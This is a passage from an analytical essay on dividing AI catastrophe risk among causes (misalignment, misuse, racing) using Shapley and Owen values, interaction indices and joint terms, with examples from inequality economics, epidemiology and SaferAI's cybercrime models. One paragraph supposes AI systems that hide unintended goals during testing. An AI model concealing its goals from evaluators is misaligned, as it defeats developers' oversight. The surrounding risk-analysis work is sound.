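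Economists have used the method to study why people claim disability insurance, why wealth differs by race and what makes economic output volatile. This is a good use for it, because a researcher can run the model with any combination of inputs. But the note's own examples show that several decisions remain:

- The researcher has to choose the outcome. The Gini index and the variance can give different shares for the same incomes.
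- Each input needs a *null value*, which replaces it when it is removed. This can be zero or some fixed level, or the researcher can leave out a whole part of the model, such as the adjustment of prices.
- The null values together define a reference model, and whatever remains in it belongs to no input.
- The researcher has to decide which inputs to treat as a group. Grouping saves computing time, but it can also change the shares.

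In a model of AI risk, the choice of null value needs the most attention, because "no racing" and "racing at its 2020 level" are different baselines. In the three-cause example, racing accounts for 3.5 of the 12 points when the baseline is no racing. Suppose instead that the baseline is racing at its 2020 level, which adds half as much risk as current racing does to every combination of the other causes. Racing then accounts for 1.75 points, while misalignment rises from 5 to 6 and misuse from 3.5 to 4.25. Racing's share of the risk falls from 29 to 15 percent, although the present risk is still 12 percent and the estimated danger of racing has not changed. The risk that racing already added in 2020 now counts toward misalignment and misuse.

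## How grouping and splitting causes changes their shares

Two analysts can agree on the baseline and on the risk under every combination of causes and still get different Shapley values if one lists misalignment as a single cause and the other lists two kinds of it separately. Shorrocks admitted that the method has this weakness, since a factor's share usually depends on how the economist treats the other factors.

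In the three-person income example with the zero baseline, wages account for 23.7 percent of inequality when capital income and social allowances are separate sources. Their share rises to 44.6 percent when Chantreuil and Trannoy combine those two into a single source. The Gini index is 0.178 for wages alone, 0.199 for the combined source alone and 0.194 for all income, so wages contribute 0.178 if they come first and −0.004 if they come second. Their share is the average of these two contributions, 0.087, divided by the total.

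Nobody's income has changed, but the comparison that favours wages most, between wages alone and no income, now has a weight of one-half instead of one-third. The calculation also no longer includes the 0.063 fall in the index from adding wages to allowances alone. With the equalised baseline, the same merger raises the share of wages only from 18.3 to 19.0 percent, so the problem is not always serious.

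### Splitting misalignment in two

An analyst who knows a lot about misalignment might well divide it into subtypes. The first could be that AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend, and the second that they hide those goals during testing. If developers would catch any system that had the first problem without the second, misalignment does harm only when both are present. Alternatively, the subtypes could be two flaws in training, either of which would produce the same dangerous systems. The table shows how each split affects the shares in the three-cause example.

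| How the list treats misalignment | Misalignment, total | Misuse | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 41.7% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Two subtypes that do harm only together | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| Two subtypes that each do the full harm alone | 30.6% | 33.3% | 36.1% |

Misalignment has the largest share in the first two rows and the smallest in the third. In all three rows, the total risk is 12 percent, and ending misalignment would lower it by 10 percentage points.

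Splitting a cause changes its share because it changes how often removing that cause ends the harm when causes are removed in random order. If misalignment is one cause, it is removed before racing in half of the orders, so it gets 1 of the 2 points of risk that need both. If it is split into two subtypes that do harm only together, removing either one ends the harm. At least one is removed before racing in two-thirds of the orders, so misalignment gets 1.33 points. If each subtype does the full harm alone, both must be removed to end the harm. Both are removed before racing in only a third of the orders, so misalignment gets 0.67 points.

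Some splits don't change a cause's total share. Misalignment would keep its 41.7 percent if each subtype accounted for half of every joint term involving misalignment and the two halves simply added up. But an analyst who finds a new subtype usually has little evidence about how it combines with the old one, so the direction of the error may be as uncertain as its size.

People who gain from a larger share could split their entries on purpose. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger in markets for machine-learning training data. Some proposals treat each owner's data set as one player and pay the owner its Shapley value. An owner can then divide the data among several subsidiaries and collect more in total, which Lee and colleagues call a "shell company attack". They prove that the attack increases the owner's total payment on average under a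 condition on how a model's performance improves with more data. Learning curves often meet this condition, because each addition of data helps less than the last and the decline in benefit gradually levels off.

They solve this by calculating a Shapley value for every data point and adding up the values within each data set. They prove that no other rule satisfies their axioms, one of which requires that a group's value not depend on how the rest of the data is divided. This works because everyone can agree on what a data point is, such as one image. A list of AI risks has no such unit. An analyst could divide misalignment by type of failure, by AI system or by company, and then divide each of these again. If the analyst treated the two subtypes that do harm only together as the smallest units, misalignment would always get 52.8 percent, but only because the analyst had stopped dividing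 there.

No other averaging rule avoids the problem completely. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no rule can satisfy all of efficiency, the null player property and *collusion neutrality*, which means that if two players start acting as one, their combined share stays the same. The Banzhaf value, which averages a cause's contribution over all combinations of the other causes with equal weight, satisfies collusion neutrality but not efficiency. It assigns misalignment 4.5 points in all three rows of the table. But racing's Banzhaf value still changes, from 3 points to 1.75 if the subtypes do harm only together, and to 4.25 if each does the full harm alone.

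### The Owen value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a partial remedy in 1977. The *Owen value* assumes that the players already belong to groups and applies the Shapley value twice, as *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes. First, the Shapley value divides the total among the groups, treating each group as a single player. Then it divides each group's share among its members. This second stage requires a worth for every smaller set of members, which is what that set would have received in the first stage if the rest of its group had been absent.

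Suppose an analyst puts misalignment and misuse in one group, because each can cause a catastrophe directly, and leaves racing by itself. The risk is 3 percent with the group alone, zero with racing alone and 12 percent with both. The group gets the average of 3 and 12, which is 7.5 percentage points, and racing gets the average of 0 and 9, which is 4.5.

To divide the 7.5 points, the analyst repeats the first stage twice, once without misuse and once without misalignment. Without misuse, misalignment produces a risk of 2 percent alone and 4 percent with racing, while racing alone produces none, so misalignment would get the average, 3 points. Without misalignment, misuse would get 1.5 points. In the second stage, misalignment contributes 3 points if it comes first and 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 if it comes second. It gets the average, 4.5 points, and misuse gets the other 3.

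*The union value* (Wiese, 2010) defines the same quantity as an average over only the orders that keep each group's members next to each other. In this example, that excludes the two orders in which racing comes between misalignment and misuse. In the remaining four, removing racing lowers the risk by 0, 0, 9 and 9 points, so the average is again 4.5. With m groups, the number of permitted orders is m! times the product of the factorials of the group sizes, which here is 2! × 2! × 1! = 4.

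The three possible pairs give three different results, in percentage points.

| Grouping | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Misalignment and misuse; racing | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Misuse and racing; misalignment | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Misalignment and racing; misuse | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Racing is level with misalignment in the second row, level with misuse in the third and last in the fourth. All of these changes come from the 6 points of risk that need all three causes. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give a formula that makes this clear. It divides each joint term equally among the groups it involves, and then equally among the causes it involves within each group:

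Owen value of cause i = the sum, over all joint terms that involve i, of joint term ÷ (number of groups involved × number of causes involved in i's group)

A joint term for two causes splits in half whether or not they belong to the same group. The 6-point term for all three causes would split into 2 points each under the Shapley value, but pairing two of them gives 3 points to the cause that stands alone and 1.5 to each paired cause. Whichever two causes are paired, the third therefore gains 1 point compared with its Shapley value, and each paired cause loses half a point.

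Owen's original axioms, as He and colleagues list them, keep Shapley's efficiency, additivity and null player property but replace symmetry with two conditions. Interchangeable causes in the same group get equal shares, and interchangeable groups get equal totals. The second condition is why a lone cause gets as much of the 6-point term as a pair. Requiring equal totals is easier to defend for two trade unions than for two headings in a report.

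Wiese also quotes a theorem by the game theorist André Casajus. If someone picks a grouping at random, in a way that favours no cause, the expected Owen values equal the Shapley values. The last three rows of the table do average to 5, 3.5 and 3.5 points. The Shapley value is therefore a cause's expected share when an analyst is sure about the list of causes but has no idea how to group them.

### When the totals survive a split

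A method has *aggregation consistency* if the shares of a cause's subtypes add up to the share the cause would get if it were not split. The Shapley value lacks this property, as the split of misalignment showed. The Owen value has it for any group the analyst has declared. If the two subtypes of misalignment form a group, and misuse and racing each stand alone, misalignment keeps its 5 points whether its subtypes do harm separately or only together.

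Shorrocks identified a condition, *separability*, under which the Shapley and Owen shares agree and the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. In the simplest case, the effects of different groups just add up:

v(S) = v(the causes in S from group 1) + v(the causes in S from group 2) + …

No joint term then involves more than one group, so grouping can't affect how any of them is divided. The three-cause example is far from separable. Whichever two causes the analyst groups, at least 7 of the 12 points come from joint terms that involve both the pair and the remaining cause. If AI risks depend on each other as strongly as most of the lists described earlier suggest, separability will rarely hold.

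Chantreuil and Trannoy tested the Owen value on a second invented set of incomes for three people. The incomes come from two market sources, labour and capital, and two welfare benefits, means-tested payments and family allowances.

| | Labour | Capital | Means-tested | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

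The Gini index for total income is 2/35, or 0.057. It is low because the person who earns the least receives the most in benefits. With the zero baseline, the four sources have these values.

| | Labour | Capital | Means-tested | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.057 | −0.053 | 0.055 | 0.112 |
| Owen value | −0.043 | −0.036 | 0.024 | 0.112 |

The paper prints minus signs in front of the last two Owen values, but both values must be positive for the row to add up to 2/35.

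Suppose next year's survey records only the total that each person receives in benefits, and all incomes stay the same. The Shapley value of labour income moves from −0.057 to −0.014, so an economist comparing the two years would find a large change even though only the recording had changed. The Owen value of labour income remains −0.043 because it does not depend on how that total is split between the two benefits. This is an advantage when comparing reports that describe some risks in more detail than others.

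### Splits inside a group

The protection doesn't cover splits within a cause's own group. Suppose again that misalignment and misuse form one group and racing stands alone, but the analyst now lists the two subtypes of misalignment as separate members of the first group. Racing keeps its 4.5 points. Misalignment's total share rises from 4.5 to 5 points if the subtypes do harm only together, and falls to 4 if each does the full harm alone. Misuse loses or gains the same amount.

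The analyst could prevent this by putting the subtypes in a smaller group inside the larger one. Chantreuil and Trannoy point out that the method extends to any number of nested levels, but somebody then has to decide how to arrange them. Sastre and Trannoy considered how to arrange sources of income, and whether to use the Owen value or an alternative called the Nested-Shapley decomposition. They concluded that neither question could be settled on theoretical grounds.

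When a harm needs every cause, joining a group lowers a cause's share, as the 6-point term showed. Game theorists call this the *Harsanyi paradox*, because players who join forces to bargain should not expect to do worse. Joining a group raises a cause's share when the members can replace one another. Suppose an attacker can cause a catastrophe with an AI model from either of two companies, and the risk is 6 percent. The Shapley value gives the attacker 4 points and each company 1. If the companies form a group, the attacker's share falls to 3 points and each company's rises to 1.5.

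With ten such companies, the Shapley value assigns 91 percent of the risk to the attacker and 9 percent to the whole industry, because the attacker is credited unless all ten companies are removed first. Treating the companies as one group restores an even split between industry and attacker. This split looks more sensible, and it does not change when a new company enters the market.

One way to avoid the Harsanyi paradox is to give larger groups more weight. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga compare the Owen value with two methods that weight each group by its size. If misalignment and misuse form one group, it gets twice the weight of racing. The 9 points that need both groups then split into 6 and 3, so racing's share drops from 4.5 points to 3. However, size weights bring back the problem that the Owen value was meant to solve, because splitting misalignment into two subtypes gives the group three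 members and reduces racing's share again, to 2.25 points.

### Choosing the groups

Shares under the Owen value depend on how the causes are grouped, and each of the three possible pairs in the example has a plausible argument behind it. An analyst who separates direct hazards from amplifiers would pair misalignment with misuse, because racing only makes the others worse. One who groups by actor might pair misalignment with racing, since AI developers are responsible for both, while misuse is mostly by outsiders. Grouping by mechanism could pair misuse with racing as human choices and leave misalignment apart as a technical failure. Racing would get 37.5 percent of the risk under the first scheme and 25 percent under the other two. Misuse would get 37.5 percent if the analyst grouped by actor and 25 percent otherwise.

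The risk function gives no reason to prefer one of these schemes, since all three analysts could use the same eight probabilities and agree about every intervention. In the games that Owen studied, the groups already existed among the players. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga give cartels, trading blocs and political parties as examples, and explain that the members of such a group agree to cooperate with outsiders only collectively. No such agreement exists between causes such as misalignment and misuse.

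A grouping is easier to justify when people or institutions act together. If a court divides damages among companies, it has good reason to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one defendant, because otherwise the owner could change everyone's payments by creating another subsidiary. A treaty might also address several causes together, so that no realistic sequence of events would separate them. In these cases the groups reflect the law or a political plan, and someone who disputes them can cite evidence. It is harder to see what evidence could show that racing should be grouped with misalignment rather than with misuse.

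Even when grouping causes is justified, there is more than one way to measure the group's contribution. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, compare three methods. The first adds up the members' Shapley values, which ignores how the members depend on each other. The second changes the game by merging the members into one player, as in the first stage of the Owen value. They prefer the third, the *Union Shapley value*, which removes the members one at a time and recalculates the Shapley values after each removal.

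In an example with four players, A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no one produces anything otherwise. Losing A and C would destroy both units, while losing A and B would destroy only one. Yet each of these pairs gets a value of 1, whether we add its members' Shapley values or merge them into a single player. The Union Shapley value gives 1 to the pair A and C but only half to the pair A and B, because B contributes nothing once A is gone.

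For misalignment and misuse together, adding their separate shares gives 8.5 points, merging them into one cause gives 7.5, and the Union Shapley value gives 6.5. Under the Union Shapley value, the shares of the pair and of racing add up to only 10 of the 12 points. Ending both misalignment and misuse would remove all 12 points, more than any of the three figures, because racing does no harm by itself.

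## Reporting joint risk instead of dividing it

The Shapley and Owen values differ in the three-cause example only in how they divide the 6 points of risk that require all three of misalignment, misuse and racing. An analyst who has no payment to divide can report those points undivided, as risk that the three causes produce together.

Game theorists call the joint terms *Harsanyi dividends*, after John Harsanyi. They calculate them by inclusion and exclusion, which means adding and subtracting the risks of smaller and smaller sets so that nothing counts twice:

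joint term of S = the sum, over all sets T within S, of (−1)^(s − t) × v(T)

Here s and t are the numbers of causes in S and T. For all three causes, the calculation is 12 − (3 + 4 + 2) + (2 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 6 points. The table lists every joint term in percentage points and how the Shapley value splits it.

| Causes | Joint term | To misalignment | To misuse | To racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 2 | | |
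| U | 1 | | 1 | |
| R | 0 | | | 0 |
| M and U | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| M and R | 2 | 1 | | 1 |
| U and R | 1 | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M, U and R | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Half of the risk needs all three causes, but readers can't work that out from the shares in the bottom row. The shares would be the same if the causes never interacted and produced 5, 3.5 and 3.5 points separately. Ending the race would then leave a risk of 8.5 percent, whereas in the three-cause example it leaves 3 percent.

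The equal split is also just one of many possible splits. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules, the *Harsanyi set*, that can split each joint term in any proportions as long as no cause gets a negative fraction and the fractions add up to one. Under these rules, racing could get anything from 0 to 9 points, misalignment from 2 to 10 and misuse from 1 to 8. The six orders of removal gave the same extremes. An analyst who publishes shares could print these ranges beside them so readers can see how much the shares depend on the rule.

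### Summarising joint effects in pairs

Ten causes have 1,023 joint terms, which is too many to print. Game theorists have therefore developed interaction indices, which can stop at pairs and fold the larger terms into them. The *Shapley interaction index* of a pair measures how much more two causes add together than separately, averaged over the other causes that might be present:

I(i, j) = the sum, over all sets T without i and j, of [t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)]

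*Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, credits the interaction index for pairs to Guillermo Owen. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens then derived the extended index from linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms and a recursive condition that relates the index of a larger set to those of smaller sets.

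For misalignment and racing, the extra effect is 4 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 2 points without misuse and 12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8 points with it. The index is the average of the two, 5. The same calculation gives 4 for misuse and racing, and 3 for misalignment and misuse. These three figures happen to add up to 12, the total risk. The Shapley values of the single causes also add up to 12, so a table that listed both would total 24 points.

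The excess can be much larger. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that if a result needs all of n causes, the indices of the pairs add up to n/2 times the result. For ten causes and a 12 percent risk, they would add up to 60 percentage points.

Their alternative, the *Shapley-Taylor index*, always adds up to the total. The analyst chooses the largest set size to report. Smaller sets keep their ordinary joint terms, and sets of the largest size also receive shares of the joint terms for bigger sets. If the analyst stops at pairs, the 6-point term for all three causes is split equally among the three pairs, so misalignment and racing get 2 points in addition to their own 2, for a total of 4. Stopping at single causes gives the Shapley value, and going up to all three leaves the joint terms unchanged.

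Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the Shapley-Taylor index puts too much into the largest sets. In their example, 11 people work on a task that takes at least two. Each person contributes one unit of output, but every pair loses 0.2 units through friction. A team of five would produce 3 units, while all 11 produce nothing, because friction among the 55 pairs cancels all 11 units. The index is zero for every person and every pair, so it shows neither the work nor the friction.

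*Faith-Shap* assigns numbers to causes and pairs so that the sum of the numbers for all the causes and pairs in S predicts v(S) as closely as possible. The numbers minimise the weighted squared errors over all sets, and the predictions must be exact when no cause is present and when all are. In the example of the 11 workers, each person gets 0.95 and each pair gets −0.191, close to the actual contribution and friction. The table compares the results for AI risk, in percentage points.

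| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| U | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 3.5 | 0 | −1 |
| M and R | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| U and R | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| M and U | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Faith-Shap fits better here too. Its predictions for the six sets of one or two causes are each off by 1 point, while the Shapley-Taylor index is exactly right for single causes but 2 points too high for every pair. However, Faith-Shap gives racing −1, although racing never lowers the risk in this example. As a prediction, this means a catastrophe probability of −1 percent in a world with only racing. Someone compressing a large computer model might accept that, but it would be a strange figure to report to a minister.

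These indices are now easy to calculate with *shapiq* (2024), a free Python package that offers all three. New indices keep appearing, such as those in *Coopetitive Index* (2025), which measure cooperation and competition within a group and have their own axioms. *ESENSC* (2026) instead offers a faster substitute for the Shapley value. The two can differ only because of joint terms that involve at least three causes but not all of them, so they are identical when there are three causes.

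An analyst who reports joint risk must still choose a baseline. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the properties of a machine-learning model's Shapley-Taylor index, like those of its Shapley value, depend on how the analyst fills in missing inputs.

### When a joint term is negative

The joint term of −5 points for the two companies with the same dangerous model corrects for counting one 5 percent risk twice. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) roughly associates positive values of the related interaction index with "and", where a result needs both factors, and negative values with "or", where either is enough. In a model that predicts house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the most influential pairs of inputs were mostly substitutes, the "or" case, probably because the inputs were correlated.

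For two causes that never prevent harm, the joint term has a definite meaning:

joint term = probability that catastrophe needs both causes − probability that either would be enough

A joint term of zero can therefore hide two effects that cancel. In the three-cause example, the term for misalignment and misuse is zero. This could mean that the two never interact, but the same risks would arise if there were a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that needs both and a 1 percent chance of one that either could cause alone. A safety team would want to know which case it faced, but couldn't tell from the risk function.

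A joint term can be negative even if the causes don't do the same thing. If two unrelated catastrophes each have a 12 percent probability, their joint term is −1.4 points, because both could happen and the probability of a catastrophe counts that case only once. The term is also negative if one cause protects against another, for instance if a company's monopoly makes misuse harder.

With three causes, the signs are harder to interpret. If a third company plans to publish the same model, each company has a term of 5 points, each pair has −5, and the three together have +5, even though no catastrophe needs all three. Suppose instead that a 6 percent risk arises when at least two of three security measures fail. Each pair of failures has a joint term of 6 points, and the three together have −12. The Shapley interaction index of every pair is zero, because the positive interaction between two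 failures when the third measure works cancels their negative interaction when it fails. A reader who saw only the zeros would wrongly conclude that the failures don't interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar case, a majority vote, to criticise the index.

Sometimes one cause reverses the effect of another, which epidemiologists call a *qualitative interaction*. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes a breast cancer trial that compared treatment with and without the drug tamoxifen. Patients under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor did better without it, and everyone else did better with it. In the earlier example, publishing AI models likewise lowered the risk by 2 points without a race and raised it by 2 points during one. Publication's Shapley value was zero, but its joint term with racing is +4 points, so a reader who sees both at least knows that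 the zero needs explaining.

### Probabilities or ratios

Whether two causes reinforce each other can depend on whether the analyst adds or multiplies their effects. VanderWeele and Knol use lung-cancer risks close to those given earlier for asbestos workers: 0.11 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 with smoking alone, 0.67 with asbestos alone and 4.50 with both. The joint term is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points, about two-thirds of the risk to workers with both exposures. But smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Multiplying these factors gives about 53, while the actual factor for both exposures is 41, so on that scale they do less harm together than expected.

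As with asbestos, any two causes that both affect a risk must interact on at least one of the two scales, so readers learn almost nothing from being told only that the causes "interact".

The three-cause example changes even more. The joint term for all three causes made up half of the risk when measured in percentage points. With the 0.1 percent background risk used earlier to make logarithms possible, it becomes a factor of 1.05, where 1 means no joint effect. The joint term for misalignment and misuse was zero in percentage points and becomes a factor of 0.13, a strong negative interaction.

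VanderWeele and Knol give an example that supports using ordinary probabilities, the additive scale, for decisions about lives. Their imaginary drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one genetic group and from 4 to 10 percent in another. The rate is multiplied by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work also favours the additive scale, partly because it matters for public health. Epidemiologists have been slow to adopt it. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61 percent examined interactions and only one reported an additive measure.

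### Terms that nobody can estimate

Joint terms are more sensitive to errors than the shares they would replace. Suppose that an expert estimates the seven risks in the three-cause example (excluding the zero for no causes), and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The error in racing's Shapley value then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, because averaging cancels some of the errors. The standard deviation is 1.4 points for the effect of ending the race and 2.6 points for the joint term of all three causes. With ten causes, it would be about 32 points for the largest joint term, which is too large for any estimate of the term to be useful.

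A single disputed guess can also change several terms. If racing alone carries a risk of 2 percent, as the expert estimated in an earlier example, the joint term for all three causes rises from 6 to 8 points. The term for misalignment and racing falls from 2 to 0, and the term for misuse and racing falls from 1 to −1.

Joint risk is hard to measure even with two causes and data from real patients. *Joint association and interaction of lipoprotein(a) and hyperuricemia with long-term outcomes* examined whether high levels of a blood fat and uric acid were more dangerous together in people with a blocked coronary artery. When the threshold for high blood fat was 300 milligrams per litre, three measures indicated extra joint risk on the additive scale. At a threshold of 500, only one of the three remained statistically significant. The researchers warn against treating the result as proof of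 a biological mechanism. Analysts of AI risk would have to choose a similar threshold for racing without comparable data on outcomes.

### A short report for three or four causes

Epidemiologists already have a simple format for reporting two causes. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to writing up such studies, recommends a table showing the effect of each exposure alone and of both together. In its example, oral contraceptives multiply the odds of a blood clot in the veins by 3.7, a mutation called factor V Leiden multiplies them by 6.9, and the two together multiply them by 34.7. Readers can compare 34.7 with the 9.6 expected if the excess risks added up, or the 25.7 expected if the effects multiplied. VanderWeele and Knol prefer to report the actual risks when a study can estimate them.

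For AI risk, it makes sense to start from the world as it is and remove causes from it.

| Causes removed | Risk that remains | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2% | 10 points |
| Misuse | 4% | 8 points |
| Racing | 3% | 9 points |
| Misalignment and misuse | 0% | 12 points |
| Misalignment and racing | 1% | 11 points |
| Misuse and racing | 2% | 10 points |

The table shows that ending any one of the three causes removes at least two-thirds of the risk, and that ending a second removes only 1 to 4 points more. It also gives the overlap between two causes. Ending misalignment removes 10 points and ending racing removes 9, but ending both removes 11, so the two share 8 points, which ending either one would remove. Fujimoto and colleagues include this overlap among their interaction indices as the *external* index. Unlike the Shapley interaction index, it requires no averaging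 over other worlds.

Besides this table, a short report on three causes would need only a few more entries:

- the total risk and the baseline for each cause
- the joint term for all three causes, in percentage points, with a plausible account of how such a catastrophe would happen
- a range for every estimate, and the competing figures where experts disagree

With four causes, the same table has ten rows, and together with the total risk it uses 11 of the 16 values of v. The other five describe worlds that lack at least three of the causes. An analyst with a computer model can put those five values in an appendix. An analyst who relies on expert judgement would do better to omit them and the joint term for all four causes, because no expert could defend the numbers.

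## Shapley shares in AI risk models

An analyst who has a formula for the risk can calculate it for every combination of causes instead of asking experts about each one. If the risk is the product of four factors, for example, the analyst needs only eight estimates, the present and baseline values of each factor, to calculate the risk for all 16 combinations.

SaferAI, a research organisation, took this approach in December 2025 to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out the general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and the organisation applied it to nine types of attack. In each of the nine models, the expected damage per year is:

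number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

In the baseline scenario, attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers compared it with a scenario in which attackers have the best AI of late 2025, and with another in which their AI can solve even the hardest tasks in two tests of hacking skill.

There is no agreed way to build such models. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on what it means. The paper treats scenario-based models like SaferAI's as one of two leading proposals, though several of the researchers who wrote it work at SaferAI.

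For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in two rounds, with a discussion in between. This procedure, a form of Delphi study, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight models, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented specialists.

### Dividing the logarithm

The SaferAI researchers used the Shapley value to divide the change in risk among the four factors, but they applied it to the logarithm of the risk. If AI raises a factor from B to U, that factor's contribution is:

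log(U × the other factors) − log(B × the other factors) = log(U ÷ B)

The other factors cancel, so each factor contributes the same amount whatever order the factors change in. Its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is therefore the logarithm of its own multiplier. In a later forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI describes the shares as "normalized logarithmic gain", which is a more informative name than "Shapley value".

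Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed, so that yearly damage rises from $1 million to $8 million. This eightfold rise is three doublings, one from the additional attempts and two from the higher success rate, so the log shares are 33 and 67 percent.

The ordinary Shapley value divides the extra $7 million instead. More attempts alone would add $1 million, and a higher success rate alone would add $3 million. The remaining $3 million arises only when both increase, so it is split equally between them. This gives $2.5 million (36 percent) to attempts and $4.5 million (64 percent) to the success rate.

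The two methods almost agree here, but they move apart as the multipliers grow.

| Attempts | Success | Total risk | Log shares | Ordinary Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.02 | × 1.04 | × 1.06 | 34% and 66% | 34% and 66% |
| × 2 | × 4 | × 8 | 33% and 67% | 36% and 64% |
| × 2 | × 100 | × 200 | 13% and 87% | 25% and 75% |
| × 10 | × 1,000 | × 10,000 | 25% and 75% | 45% and 55% |

In the last row, about 90 percent of the increase requires both changes, and the ordinary Shapley value splits that part equally. The SaferAI researchers regard this kind of result as a flaw. They say their form avoids cases in which the Shapley value gives necessary factors too little credit by spreading it across other factors.

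Log shares avoid the equal split, but they don't give a factor credit for being necessary. Every factor in a product is necessary, since there is no damage without attackers or without successful attacks, yet a factor that AI leaves unchanged gets a log share of zero. Log shares measure only how much each factor grew proportionally, compared with the others.

A cause's share of the increase differs from the damage someone could prevent by reversing that cause. In the $8 million case, returning the success rate to its old level would save $6 million, or 86 percent of the increase, though its log share is 67 percent. Returning attempts to their old level would save $4 million, or 57 percent, though their log share is 33 percent.

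The researchers justify the logarithm by noting that Shapley values add up while the factors in their models multiply. However, Shapley values add up on any scale, as the 36 and 64 percent do, so this does not settle which scale to use. In machine learning too, an input's importance depends on both the model and the scale of value, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026). Banks have a similar problem when their forecasts of loan losses turn out wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) divides the gap among three models, which predict defaults, the loss on each default and early repayments. It applies the ordinary Shapley value to the loss itself, so the shares are in money. An insurer would probably also want shares in money for cybercrime losses.

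The choice of scale can't change which factor ranks first, though, because the factor that grows by the largest multiple gets the largest share on both scales.

### Shares from small changes

Another recent model avoids orders of removal by using marginal effects, the changes in risk that small changes in each component produce. *CENTRY* (2026) gives an AI system three component risk ratings and combines them into a total. The share of each component is:

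(marginal effect of the component × its present rating) ÷ total risk

These shares add up to 100 percent if doubling all the ratings doubles the risk. *CENTRY* treats this as an assumption that suits some deliberately simple models. The assumption fails for SaferAI's model, where doubling all four factors multiplies the damage by 16. Raising any one factor by 1 percent raises the damage by 1 percent, so each factor would get a share of 100 percent and the shares would add up to 400 percent.

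Even where the condition holds, the marginal method's result can differ from the Shapley value. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) compares the two methods for investments whose risk is the standard deviation of their returns. If two unrelated investments have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their combined standard deviation is 5. Chen's formulas give Shapley values of 2 and 3, while the marginal method gives 1.8 and 3.2. Chen considers both divisions fair but prefers the Shapley value for complicated functions, partly because the marginal method works only for risks that scale in this way.

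### What SaferAI found

None of the four factors drives the increase in all nine models. A factor that matters a lot in one model can be negligible in another, or even reduce the damage. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts explained that more attempts raise an attacker's risk of detection, and that attackers may lack the infrastructure for more attacks.

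Some shares are negative. With the AI of late 2025, the expected damage falls below the baseline in two of the models, and in one of these all four factors fall. One explanation from the simulated experts is that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average even when they expected AI to make little difference. A negative share may therefore come from the way the researchers obtained the estimates.

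The positive shares may be distorted too. In the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Suppose the number of attackers and the success rate both rise fourfold, so each should get half of the increase. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers 70 percent too low, that number seems to rise by a factor of only 1.2, and its log share drops to 12 percent. If the number of attackers had only doubled, the same error would make it seem to fall, and its share would be negative.

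The shares may also divide a different total from the one the models produce. The researchers calculate the shares from the average of each factor, but they calculate total damage by multiplying each expert's estimates and averaging the products. If one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it triples both attempts and the success rate, the average total is five times the baseline. The average attempts and average success rate are each twice the baseline, so the shares would divide an increase to four times the baseline.

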